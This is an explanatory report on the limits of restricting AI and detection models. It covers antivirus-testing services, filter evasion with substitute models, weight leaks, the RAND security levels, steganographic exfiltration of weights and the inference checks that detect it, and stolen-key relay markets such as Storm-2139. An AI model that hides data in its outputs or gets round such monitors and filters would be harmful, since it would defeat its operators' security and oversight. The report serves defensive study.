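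Trend Micro logged these requests for almost five years and began working with the FBI in 2014. The requests stopped in May 2017, after the arrests. The company had almost no record of file scans, because Scan4You usually kept that reporting channel switched off. Trend Micro could therefore see little of how Scan4You used its product unless its own servers had to supply the answer.

Scan4You ran for years after Trend Micro identified it, even though the company had good visibility into the service. It is unclear where the customers went after it closed. Requests from VirusCheckMate, a rival service, stayed roughly flat in the following weeks, and Trend Micro inferred that most of Scan4You's users had given up on such services. That inference is weak because the company could count only checks of web addresses, so it would not have seen criminals who moved to private file testing, and some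 gangs already ran private services.

Services for testing malware against antivirus software were still operating in 2025. On 27 May, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest services of its kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators made undercover purchases, seized four domains and a server, and linked the services to known ransomware groups through email addresses and other data. According to SecurityWeek, some of this data came from AVCheck's own database. The antivirus vendors had no log of who had been testing files, but AVCheck had kept customer records, which the police obtained. The Dutch police had also set up a fake login page to confront and warn users. Red Hot Cyber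 reports that a suspect was later arrested at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

### A spam filter that published its scores

Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. In 2019, its system was writing numerical scores into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never display. Researchers collected these scores and trained a substitute model to predict them. They used the substitute to learn what earned good scores, then wrote emails that the live system scored as harmless, according to AVID (2023), a database of failures in AI systems. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's record of the flaw, calls the substitute a "copy-cat" model.

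The output of Proofpoint's filter contained enough detail for the researchers to build a replacement without copying the software. They could then study the replacement without sending more mail through the real filter. A numerical score reveals more than a verdict because it shows whether a change to a message has helped, even when the filter still rejects the message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) pointed out that customers commonly use the affected engine together with a second scoring service. This makes the combined verdict harder to predict from one engine's scores, but only for customers who use both.

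### What the remedies delay

A provider can regain its log of queries by keeping part of the check on a server, but only if the program cannot produce a verdict without that server. Trend Micro's file reporting was optional, so Scan4You could switch it off and still get results. The ratings of web addresses existed only on the company's servers, so checking an address required querying them.

A server check also somewhat reduces the user's privacy. Struppek and colleagues object that the provider must be able to read the pictures to compute a second hash on the server, which undermines the reason for computing the first one on the phone. Apple's threshold would have limited this access to accounts with many matches. Sending only hashes to the server would reveal less, but it would still reveal something about the pictures. A simple classifier given only a picture's 96-bit hash picked the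 right category out of 85 about 9 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

Apple's second check applied only to photos that the phone had already matched, so it could reject false matches but could not find photos the phone had missed. Anyone who evaded the model on the phone therefore evaded the whole system. A server that examined every photo could catch what the phone missed, but this would amount to the scanning Apple had set out to avoid.

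Frequent updates make an attacker repeat work, since a file that passed last month's version may fail this month's. They do little against someone who also receives the updates. Antivirus products change constantly, and Scan4You's operators installed each new version like any other customer, which took work but kept their results current. Updating also doesn't remove the copies of the old version that people have already made. Attackers can probably still practise on those copies in place of the current version, since attacks carry over much better between deepfake detectors that share their preliminary training.

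Apple has updated NeuralHash since cancelling the plan. The model is still on its devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, and new files appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that nobody had yet reverse-engineered the new version. This blocked attacks that depend on reading the model, at least for the time being, but the two researchers could still run it using the files on a device and publicly available code.

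Researchers tested Apple's NeuralHash for accidental collisions, in which different photos that nobody had altered to match produce the same hash. If a 96-bit hash spread pictures evenly, the first collision would appear after about 2^48 pictures, or 281 trillion. Using the old version on a collection of 202,599 celebrity photos, they found the first after about 70,000. The whole collection produced 12 collisions, and 270 when they blurred the photos heavily. The new version produced more than 1,000 on the heavily blurred photos. Neither version produced any on a set of pictures without people, so the problem seems to lie in how NeuralHash handles faces, and the update did not fix it. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced their results and was looking into solutions.

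Code obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. The new NeuralHash gives some idea of what obfuscation can achieve, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel do not say whether Apple obfuscated it deliberately. PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that Microsoft helped to develop in 2009, is an older example. More than 150 organisations use it, and Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm. After several leaks, anyone can download code that calculates PhotoDNA hashes, and researchers have used it for years without a public account of the mathematics. Using the leaked code, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found two different faces whose hashes matched under a threshold that earlier research had considered safe.

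Obfuscation therefore delays the most precise attacks, which require knowing how the model will respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The length of the delay depends on how determined someone is to read the program, and AI models that are good at analysing software will probably shorten it. Someone who can run the program without limit can also estimate the model's responses by testing small changes, or use its answers to train a readable substitute.

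Protected hardware makes a model harder to read than obfuscation does. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot inspect it. Before sending the model, the provider requests an attestation from the chip, a signed statement that it is genuine and is running the expected program. The provider then sends the model in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt it. An enclave can also enforce a limit on the number of checks. Obfuscated code cannot do this reliably, because its holder can remove the counter or restore an earlier copy of the program. But a limit high enough for someone importing ten years of family photos also lets an attacker run many tests, and an attacker can buy more devices.

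These enclaves protect best against remote intruders, but here the adversary owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and memory and recovered secret keys from it, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With an attestation key, an attacker can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one, and a provider that trusts the signature will send it the model. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and the owner has both. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their enclaves are designed to withstand.

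The researchers attacked servers with removable memory modules. Phones usually have their memory stacked on the processor or soldered beside it, which makes it harder to tap, so the same method would take more skill and expense. That would stop most people from extracting a model, but one person who succeeds can publish the files for everyone else, as Ygvar did. A provider that learns of a stolen attestation key can reject it in future, but cannot take back a model it has already sent. Malware writers can also learn from the detector without breaking the enclave if the program shows its users whether a file has passed.

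## Model weights sent to approved researchers

Anyone who receives a model as files can copy it without having to extract it. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. *Runaway LLaMA* lists four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. About a week after the announcement, anyone could download the weights.

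### LLaMA and an early Mistral model

CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), Meta intended the weights for approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Approved users downloaded the files and ran the models on their own machines, so after approving someone, Meta had only its licence terms to rely on.

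On 2 or 3 March (reports differ), a user called "llamanon" posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. More links soon followed, and someone proposed adding one to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Meta responded with takedown requests. In March it filed a copyright complaint against a GitHub project with a script that downloaded the files, and GitHub removed the project. Such requests make the files harder to find through well-known sites, but they don't remove copies that people have already saved.

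On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) describes Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently "minimal". In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), the senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks of the release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was freely available. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open approach to AI research.

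Meta's next release, Llama 2 in July 2023, had no comparable vetting. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, including most businesses. How much the leak influenced this decision is unclear. Open release removes the risk of leaks by giving up the restriction, which makes sense only if the developer is willing to let anyone have the model.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, although it had given its model to customers instead of researchers. A model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online and spread through 4chan. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest openly released model in most early tests. Users guessed that it came from Mistral, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January. His post, reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.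 Mistral had built the model, an old one, from Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly".

The research organisation RAND (2024) wrote that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on both leaks.

### Why one recipient is enough

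The senators criticised Meta's vetting, but the number of recipients matters just as much. Suppose a developer sends weights to 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking them. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent.

To bring the risk of a leak down to 10 percent, the developer would have to cut the list to about 105 people or vet recipients well enough to lower each person's chance of leaking to about one in 9,500. No interview or background check can measure trustworthiness that finely. The risk also grows over time, because even a careful recipient may later lose a laptop. If the 0.1 percent is an annual risk, the chance of a leak within three years is about 95 percent.

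Treating leaks as independent is a simplification, because recipients share computers, employers and software. Suppose the 1,000 people work in 100 groups of ten, each group keeps one copy on a shared server, and the only danger is a break-in, which has a 0.1 percent chance of happening at each server. The copy each person uses still has a 0.1 percent risk of leaking, but the chance of at least one leak falls to about 10 percent, because leaks that tend to happen together leave more scenarios with no leak.

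An average can also hide a few very risky recipients. One applicant who intends to publish the files makes a leak nearly certain, even if the other 999 are careful. Mistral's leak came through a customer's employee, so a developer may need to count everyone at each recipient organisation who can access the files, including people it has never heard of.

The same calculation applies to passwords for a hosted model, except that the provider can close a hijacked account.

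### Marked copies

A developer can try to discourage leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough to number 1,000 recipients, and a model with billions of parameters has plenty of room for them. The developer could make tiny changes to selected parameters, or train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. With the second method, the developer can check for the mark even when somebody is running the model behind a website and has not published the files.

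If a marked copy appears online, the developer can check the mark against its records to find out who received that copy. This does not prove that the recipient leaked it deliberately, as an intruder or a colleague may have taken it. People can damage marks by accident. Many users quantise a model, or store each parameter with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding can erase a mark hidden in the last digits. Further training may weaken other marks, and two recipients who compare their copies can see where they differ.

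Mensch said that the leaked Mistral copy was quantised and "watermarked", a detail that VentureBeat also reported. He did not say whether the watermark was unique to the customer or how Mistral had traced the leak. The case shows that a developer can identify the source of a leak within days, but it is not evidence that Mistral used the watermark to do so.

Even a perfect mark in the weights identifies the leaker only after the leak. The risk of being identified may deter someone with a job or a research career to lose, and the developer can exclude a known leaker from the next release. But the developer cannot recall the leaked files, and the model runs equally well with or without the mark for anyone who obtains them.

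### Weights that stay with the developer

Most developers of restricted models now keep the weights on their own servers instead of sending out copies, but employees, suppliers and hackers may still reach the files. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking staff into revealing passwords to an armed break-in. It also described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

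| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access controls and sign-in with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for sign-in |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
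| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outbound data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network or sealed special-purpose devices; eight independent layers of defence |

RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. With the 0.1 percent chance per person from the earlier example, 20 people give a 2 percent chance of at least one leak, compared with 63 percent for 1,000. Some of RAND's experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

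Outsiders have little hard evidence of how secure leading developers are. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that it had reached SL2. In May of that year Anthropic activated ASL-3, a standard from its own scale that, unlike RAND's SL3, left out the threat from sophisticated insiders. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judged security at the leading companies to be "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, so ratings like these depend partly on what the companies choose to disclose.

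No developer appears to have reached SL5. RAND called it "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It started with requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new hardware, because a company cannot add these quickly after it has trained a dangerous model.

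### Limits on outbound data

Because model weights are large, a defender can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves each day. The biggest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A thief who can send data out at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary office connection, needs about three hours to copy them. If the hardware lets only one gigabyte leave each day, the same theft takes 130 days, even if nobody notices the thief.

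RAND recommends much tighter limits. At SL4, the connections out of the protected area should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the 130-gigabyte model, that is 6.5 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. Hardware should enforce the limit, for example through low-capacity cables, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

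The calculation is less reassuring if the thief doesn't need every bit. A model often still works well when stored with four bits per parameter instead of 16, which cuts its size to a quarter. The 65-billion-parameter model would shrink to 32.5 gigabytes and could be copied out in about 33 days at one gigabyte a day. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the files. On that assumption, a thief limited to 6.5 gigabytes a year would need two years instead of 20, so the developer should set a lower limit.

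Research staff can often work under such limits, because a graph or a test score takes up very little space. Serving the public is harder. A language model produces text in tokens, or pieces of words, of roughly four bytes each, so one gigabyte a day is enough for about 250 million tokens, or 500,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A service with hundreds of millions of users would need many times that. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

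Thiergart and colleagues avoid this conflict by designing for models that a company uses internally, on a network with no outside connections. But computers in different cities exchange huge amounts of data when they train a model together, and under the draft, people would have to carry that data between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

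### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public service must send text to its users, so an intruder who controls the server can hide data in that text. Many words in an answer could be replaced by others that read equally well. The intruder can agree with an accomplice that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, and then collect the answers as an ordinary customer. Hiding a message in harmless-looking material is called steganography. Because the answers read normally, a filter that looks for strange text will not find the message.

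*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking the model's choice of words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the later picks. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer. In the proposed scheme, the provider logs the prompt, answer and seed of every request. A separate, trusted server replays a random sample and looks for tokens the model should not have picked.

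Even a computer that has not been tampered with may give a different answer when it reruns the same query. It rounds numbers as it calculates, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with how busy the machine is. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could happen at about 2 percent of tokens. Their check estimates how likely an untampered machine was to produce each token and accepts those that rounding could plausibly explain.

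An intruder who wants to avoid detection can then encode data only in choices among tokens that the check accepts. If it accepts k tokens at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. If it accepts two tokens at 2 percent of positions and one everywhere else, the capacity averages 0.02 bits per token, so a 500-token answer can hide about ten bits.

The researchers tested this on four open models, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an intruder could smuggle out less than 0.5 percent as much information as without the check. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model by hiding it in a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Replaying an answer also takes much less computing time than generating it, because the trusted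 server can check all the tokens at once.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as 1 percent in their abstract and 0.01 percent in their introduction. The difference matters because the check tests every token. If errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have at least one token wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the time at the lower rate and over 99 percent of the time at the higher one. The researchers let each provider decide how to combine the results for individual tokens into an alarm.

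Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest option, raising an alarm at the first token the check classes as dangerous. They simulated streams of 250 answers from each of four models. The alarm went off in at least 98 percent of the innocent streams. It never went off for an intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder used only tokens that were likely under the model, which the check classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

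Their alternative combines weak evidence from many answers. A score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding rarely causes, and falls when it doesn't. They use trusted traffic to set the size of each step so that innocent traffic does not push the score up on average. The chance that innocent traffic ever brings the score to 200, the alarm threshold, is therefore at most 1 in 200. They allow another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring the trusted traffic, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while customers' prompts and the provider's machines stay much as they were during that measurement.

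The new method caught an intruder who didn't know the seed in every simulated stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. The method caught this second kind of intruder in every stream from one model at 0.026 bits per token, but in none of the streams from Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token.

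At that rate, smuggling out 130 gigabytes would take about 34 trillion tokens, which is a serious obstacle even for a large service. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. The check is therefore useful for protecting weights but protects small secrets on the same server much less well.

This assumes that the intruder has not also taken over the logs or the trusted server, and has no other way to send data out. The check passes honest answers, so a customer can still train a substitute model on them.

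### Insiders

An employee may be able to copy confidential material directly instead of extracting it through the model's answers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Starting in 2022, Ding had pasted thousands of pages of confidential material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

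The files described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its AI models. They covered the design of its specialised AI chips and the systems built around them, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include the weights of any model.

A limit on outbound data would have done little to stop this, because thousands of pages of text fit easily into one gigabyte. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that even a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass on some know-how. A competitor would still need chips, data and time to turn such knowledge into a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

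To guard against insiders, RAND recommends background checks, regular screening of people with access to the weights, and a second person's approval for sensitive actions. It also wants staff to know how to report a worrying colleague. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

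## Stolen keys and resold accounts

Someone may need only a copy of a company's API key to use its AI account. In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used copied keys to sell access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft limits the service to customers who meet its eligibility criteria, so the buyers were using other people's credentials to bypass that restriction.

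### Storm-2139

Most of the public detail comes from Microsoft's lawsuit against the group, so it is one side's allegations. Microsoft wrote in its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) that in late July 2024 it discovered someone using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It concluded that thieves had systematically taken keys from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of them. Microsoft's public statement from the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, was more definite and described "exposed customer credentials scraped from public sources". Both accounts can be true if some keys came from public code and others from elsewhere. At least one defendant had a history on a site that trades in breached data.

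The group's creators wrote the tools, and its providers adapted them and sold access, often at several levels of service and price. A buyer opened a program called de3u and typed a description of a picture. The program sent the request to a proxy server, which attached a stolen key and passed the request to Azure as if the real customer had sent it. The picture came back by the same route. Buyers did not have to write code or find their own key.

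According to Microsoft, the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The tools also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts into safer ones. They told the user when Azure's filter had rejected a prompt, which Microsoft says helped the group work out how to get past the filter.

Microsoft's description of the case suggests that it detected the group through the content of its requests. Azure's monitoring classifies prompts and pictures and tracks how often and how badly each customer's requests break the rules. It normally keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that staff can review anything it flags. Three of the users Microsoft later traced did not appear to have made anything prohibited, so a content filter would have had nothing to flag. Microsoft also lets some approved customers loosen the filter or switch off abuse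 monitoring, for instance because they handle confidential data. A thief with one of their keys would presumably get the same exemption.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and told the court that the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. By Microsoft's dates, the scheme was still running on 17 September, more than seven weeks after the first use the company cites.

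On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The federal court in Virginia let the company seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, members began blaming one another. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers tips about their colleagues, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. By 27 February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing criminal referrals. It dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois, at least for now, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

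The lawsuit removed a sales channel and identified the people behind several aliases. It could not take back the proxy software, which was in public code repositories, and Microsoft warned that the defendants "would likely resume their attacks" if they got more credentials.

### Why a key is easy to abuse

An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. That allows more than 10^80 combinations, too many to guess, so a thief has to copy a key from somewhere. A copied key works as well for the thief as for the owner, because the server checks that the key is valid but usually not who is sending the request or from where. A second sign-in step would be impractical because programs send requests at all hours with nobody there to approve them.

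Keys leak because programs need them, so they must be stored where the programs can read them. Programmers write keys into their code and then publish the code by mistake, and thieves run tools that search repositories for them. Infostealers on an employee's computer copy saved keys as well as login sessions. Programs also use software packages from public libraries, and if someone adds malicious code to a package, it can read the keys of the programs that install it.

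Exposed servers are a growing source of stolen keys. Many companies run an AI gateway, a server that holds keys for several model providers and forwards staff requests to them. One break-in at a gateway can therefore expose accounts with several providers. Microsoft (2026) described attacks on three AI systems that their owners had left reachable from the internet. Between them, systems of this kind held providers' keys, keys issued by the gateway itself, and database logins.

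Attackers can sometimes use a language model without stealing a key. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, January 2026) reports that the question in its title appeared repeatedly in the logs of a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract intruders. The senders were looking for language models that they could use for free without a login, and a sensible reply would show that they had found one. Customer-support chatbots have the same weakness if they answer questions unrelated to the business.

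### What LLMjacking costs

In May 2024, the security firm Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for running language models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. In the first case it described, intruders had stolen cloud credentials from a server with an unpatched flaw, apparently to resell access through a proxy program that also appears in Microsoft's complaint. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Later that year, it estimated more than $100,000 a day for a newer, more expensive model.

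These are worst-case estimates. They assume that the thief uses the models around the clock, as fast as the account's limits allow, and few thieves have enough customers to do that. At $15 per million tokens, an account limited to a million tokens a minute can run up charges of $21,600 a day.

Measured figures are rarer and lower than estimates. In early 2025 Sysdig read the usage counter on one proxy that ran on stolen keys and found about two billion tokens used in four and a half days, worth almost $50,000 at official prices. That is about $11,000 a day, roughly a quarter of the first worst-case estimate. The proxy could also spread this use over many victims' keys.

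Microsoft's lawsuit adds little to this. The company said that Storm-2139 had cost it "well over" $5,000, but $5,000 is the minimum loss that US computer-crime law requires for this kind of claim. As an alternative to actual damages, Microsoft asked for between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of getting around its protections. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, but the law sets those rates regardless of what the victim lost. The sender of one emailed tip described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and wrote of "potentially stealing millions from Azure". The sender may have been a rival, and Microsoft did not repeat the claim in its complaint.

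By the winter of 2025–26, attackers had begun searching systematically for exposed AI servers. Security researchers recorded roughly 35,000 attack sessions in a campaign they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The attackers found servers through public scanning services and tested which models each one offered and how good its answers were. A marketplace linked to the campaign then sold discounted access to models from more than 30 providers. The 35,000 figure is a count of sessions, so one machine repeatedly probing one server would add to it each time. It does not measure the number of victims or the money involved.

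*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Google that hackers linked to China were running AI inside the cloud accounts of organisations they had broken into. The victim pays for the computing. If the hackers install a model with downloadable weights there, no AI company receives the prompts, and only the victim or the cloud company could notice.

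### How a relay service works

Storm-2139's proxy was a relay service that ran on stolen keys. Most of the relays that investigators described in 2026 use a wider range of accounts, including some that people opened for the purpose or agreed to share.

A customer pays the relay, which issues them a key. The customer changes one setting in their software so that requests go to the relay's server instead of the provider's. The relay checks the customer's balance, picks an account from its pool, and forwards the request with that account's credential. The provider sees only the pooled account and the relay's network address, because the customer gave any name or payment details to the relay.

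This breaks the link between an account and a person, because one customer's requests may pass through several accounts and one account may carry requests from many customers. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that the mix of traffic can make malicious activity difficult to detect. A provider needs to compare many accounts at once to tell relayed requests from ordinary ones.

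This kind of software has legitimate uses. Companies use similar gateways to control costs, and services such as OpenRouter resell many models under agreements with their makers. But according to SOCRadar, the security firm Mandiant has named Claude Relay Service, one of the most common relay programs, among the tools of a hacking group it tracks.

### A market that advertises openly

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, so users there buy access through relays, which forward their requests through accounts registered abroad. In *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation for the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) found resellers advertising on GitHub, the messaging service Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and taking payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The article opens in a Beijing office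 building where about six tenants sell this access. That detail comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes it to one occupant and puts the number of tenants in the building at roughly 30.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets it suspects of Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. Eagerness to try the models would explain this, but Chainalysis says its data cannot confirm the cause. Its method also misses customers who pay by WeChat or Alipay.

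*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays and found that the cheapest typically charged 97.8 percent less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated the resale market in 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explained how resellers can afford this. Some open accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that comes with each one. Some buy other people's unused allowances or exploit discounts for companies and universities. Others divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because the full allowance would cost far more than $200 at pay-per-token prices. Some also pay with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not measure how much of the supply comes from this.

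Relays can also cheat their customers. A customer who pays for an expensive model cannot easily tell whether the relay has passed the request to a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by Germany's CISPA research centre, in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with 84 percent for the official version. Operators can also read every prompt and answer. Chinese developers described relays selling these records, and US agencies have warned that Chinese companies use American models' answers to train rivals, but Qian could not verify how widely relays take part in this trade. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that China's own Ministry of State Security cautioned developers in June 2026 about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on relay platforms.

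It is unclear how much providers lose to the trade, because many relays pay for at least some of what they use. The Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) that grey-market buyers had brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion in income, which is another upper estimate. Closing an account may lose the provider a paying customer, but an account that runs on free credit or a stolen card costs the provider money for as long as it stays open.

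Nearly all these buyers want models that anyone in a supported country can use. Qian's buyers, who include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers, are evading a geographical restriction. Someone with worse intentions could use the same methods, but the size of the market is weak evidence of how many people use relays to cause harm.

### Counting the relays

Press reports in September 2026 gave two different counts of the relays serving China, both from the security firm Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that the researchers first confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the total later grew to more than 80,000.

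Both figures count servers, not customers, accounts or businesses, and one operator can run many servers. The details Markovic reports concern all or part of the first count. Of the 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran a program called sub2api and 1,353 ran the older Claude Relay Service, both by the same developer. The relays were spread across 457 networks, none of which held more than about 11 percent of them, so no single hosting company could shut the market down.

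The researchers examined much smaller groups of servers more closely. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that they analysed a sample of 100 servers and found them carrying traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. In one cluster of 304 relays, they saw connections from more than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong. Over eight days in late August, those addresses sent about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7.

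Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It could also come from ordinary programming work, since a coding assistant may resend long files and the earlier conversation with each request and get back only a few lines. The researchers could not read the prompts, so they could not tell which it was.

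Sub2api's GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access to models through relays, two sell accounts, and seven sell residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from an ordinary household.

### What each defence stops

The usual defences against account misuse were mostly designed to stop theft. The table shows how well they work when the owner willingly lets others use the account, or opened it under a false identity.

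| Defence | Someone steals the credential | The owner resells access | Someone opens the account under a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | Ends the misuse when the key expires | No effect | No effect |
| Keys tied to a device or network | Stops most use of a copied key elsewhere | Little effect | Little effect |
| Spending caps | Limits the bill | Limits sales per account | Limits use per account |
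| Secret scanning | Finds keys that leaked in public | No effect | No effect |
| Identity checks at sign-up | No effect | Makes a closed account harder to replace | Stops applicants without a convincing identity |

Short-lived keys give a thief less time to use each one. If a key lasts seven days, as in the Anthropic programme for security professionals, and leaks at a random moment, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average. Storm-2139 used stolen keys over at least 53 days, so weekly replacement would have forced it to steal from the same customer about seven more times. Replacement helps most when a key was left in old code, since malware still on the customer's machine can copy the new key too. For programs that need lasting access, Microsoft advises customers to sign them in through its identity system, which issues tokens, or else to replace keys regularly and keep track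 of who has them.

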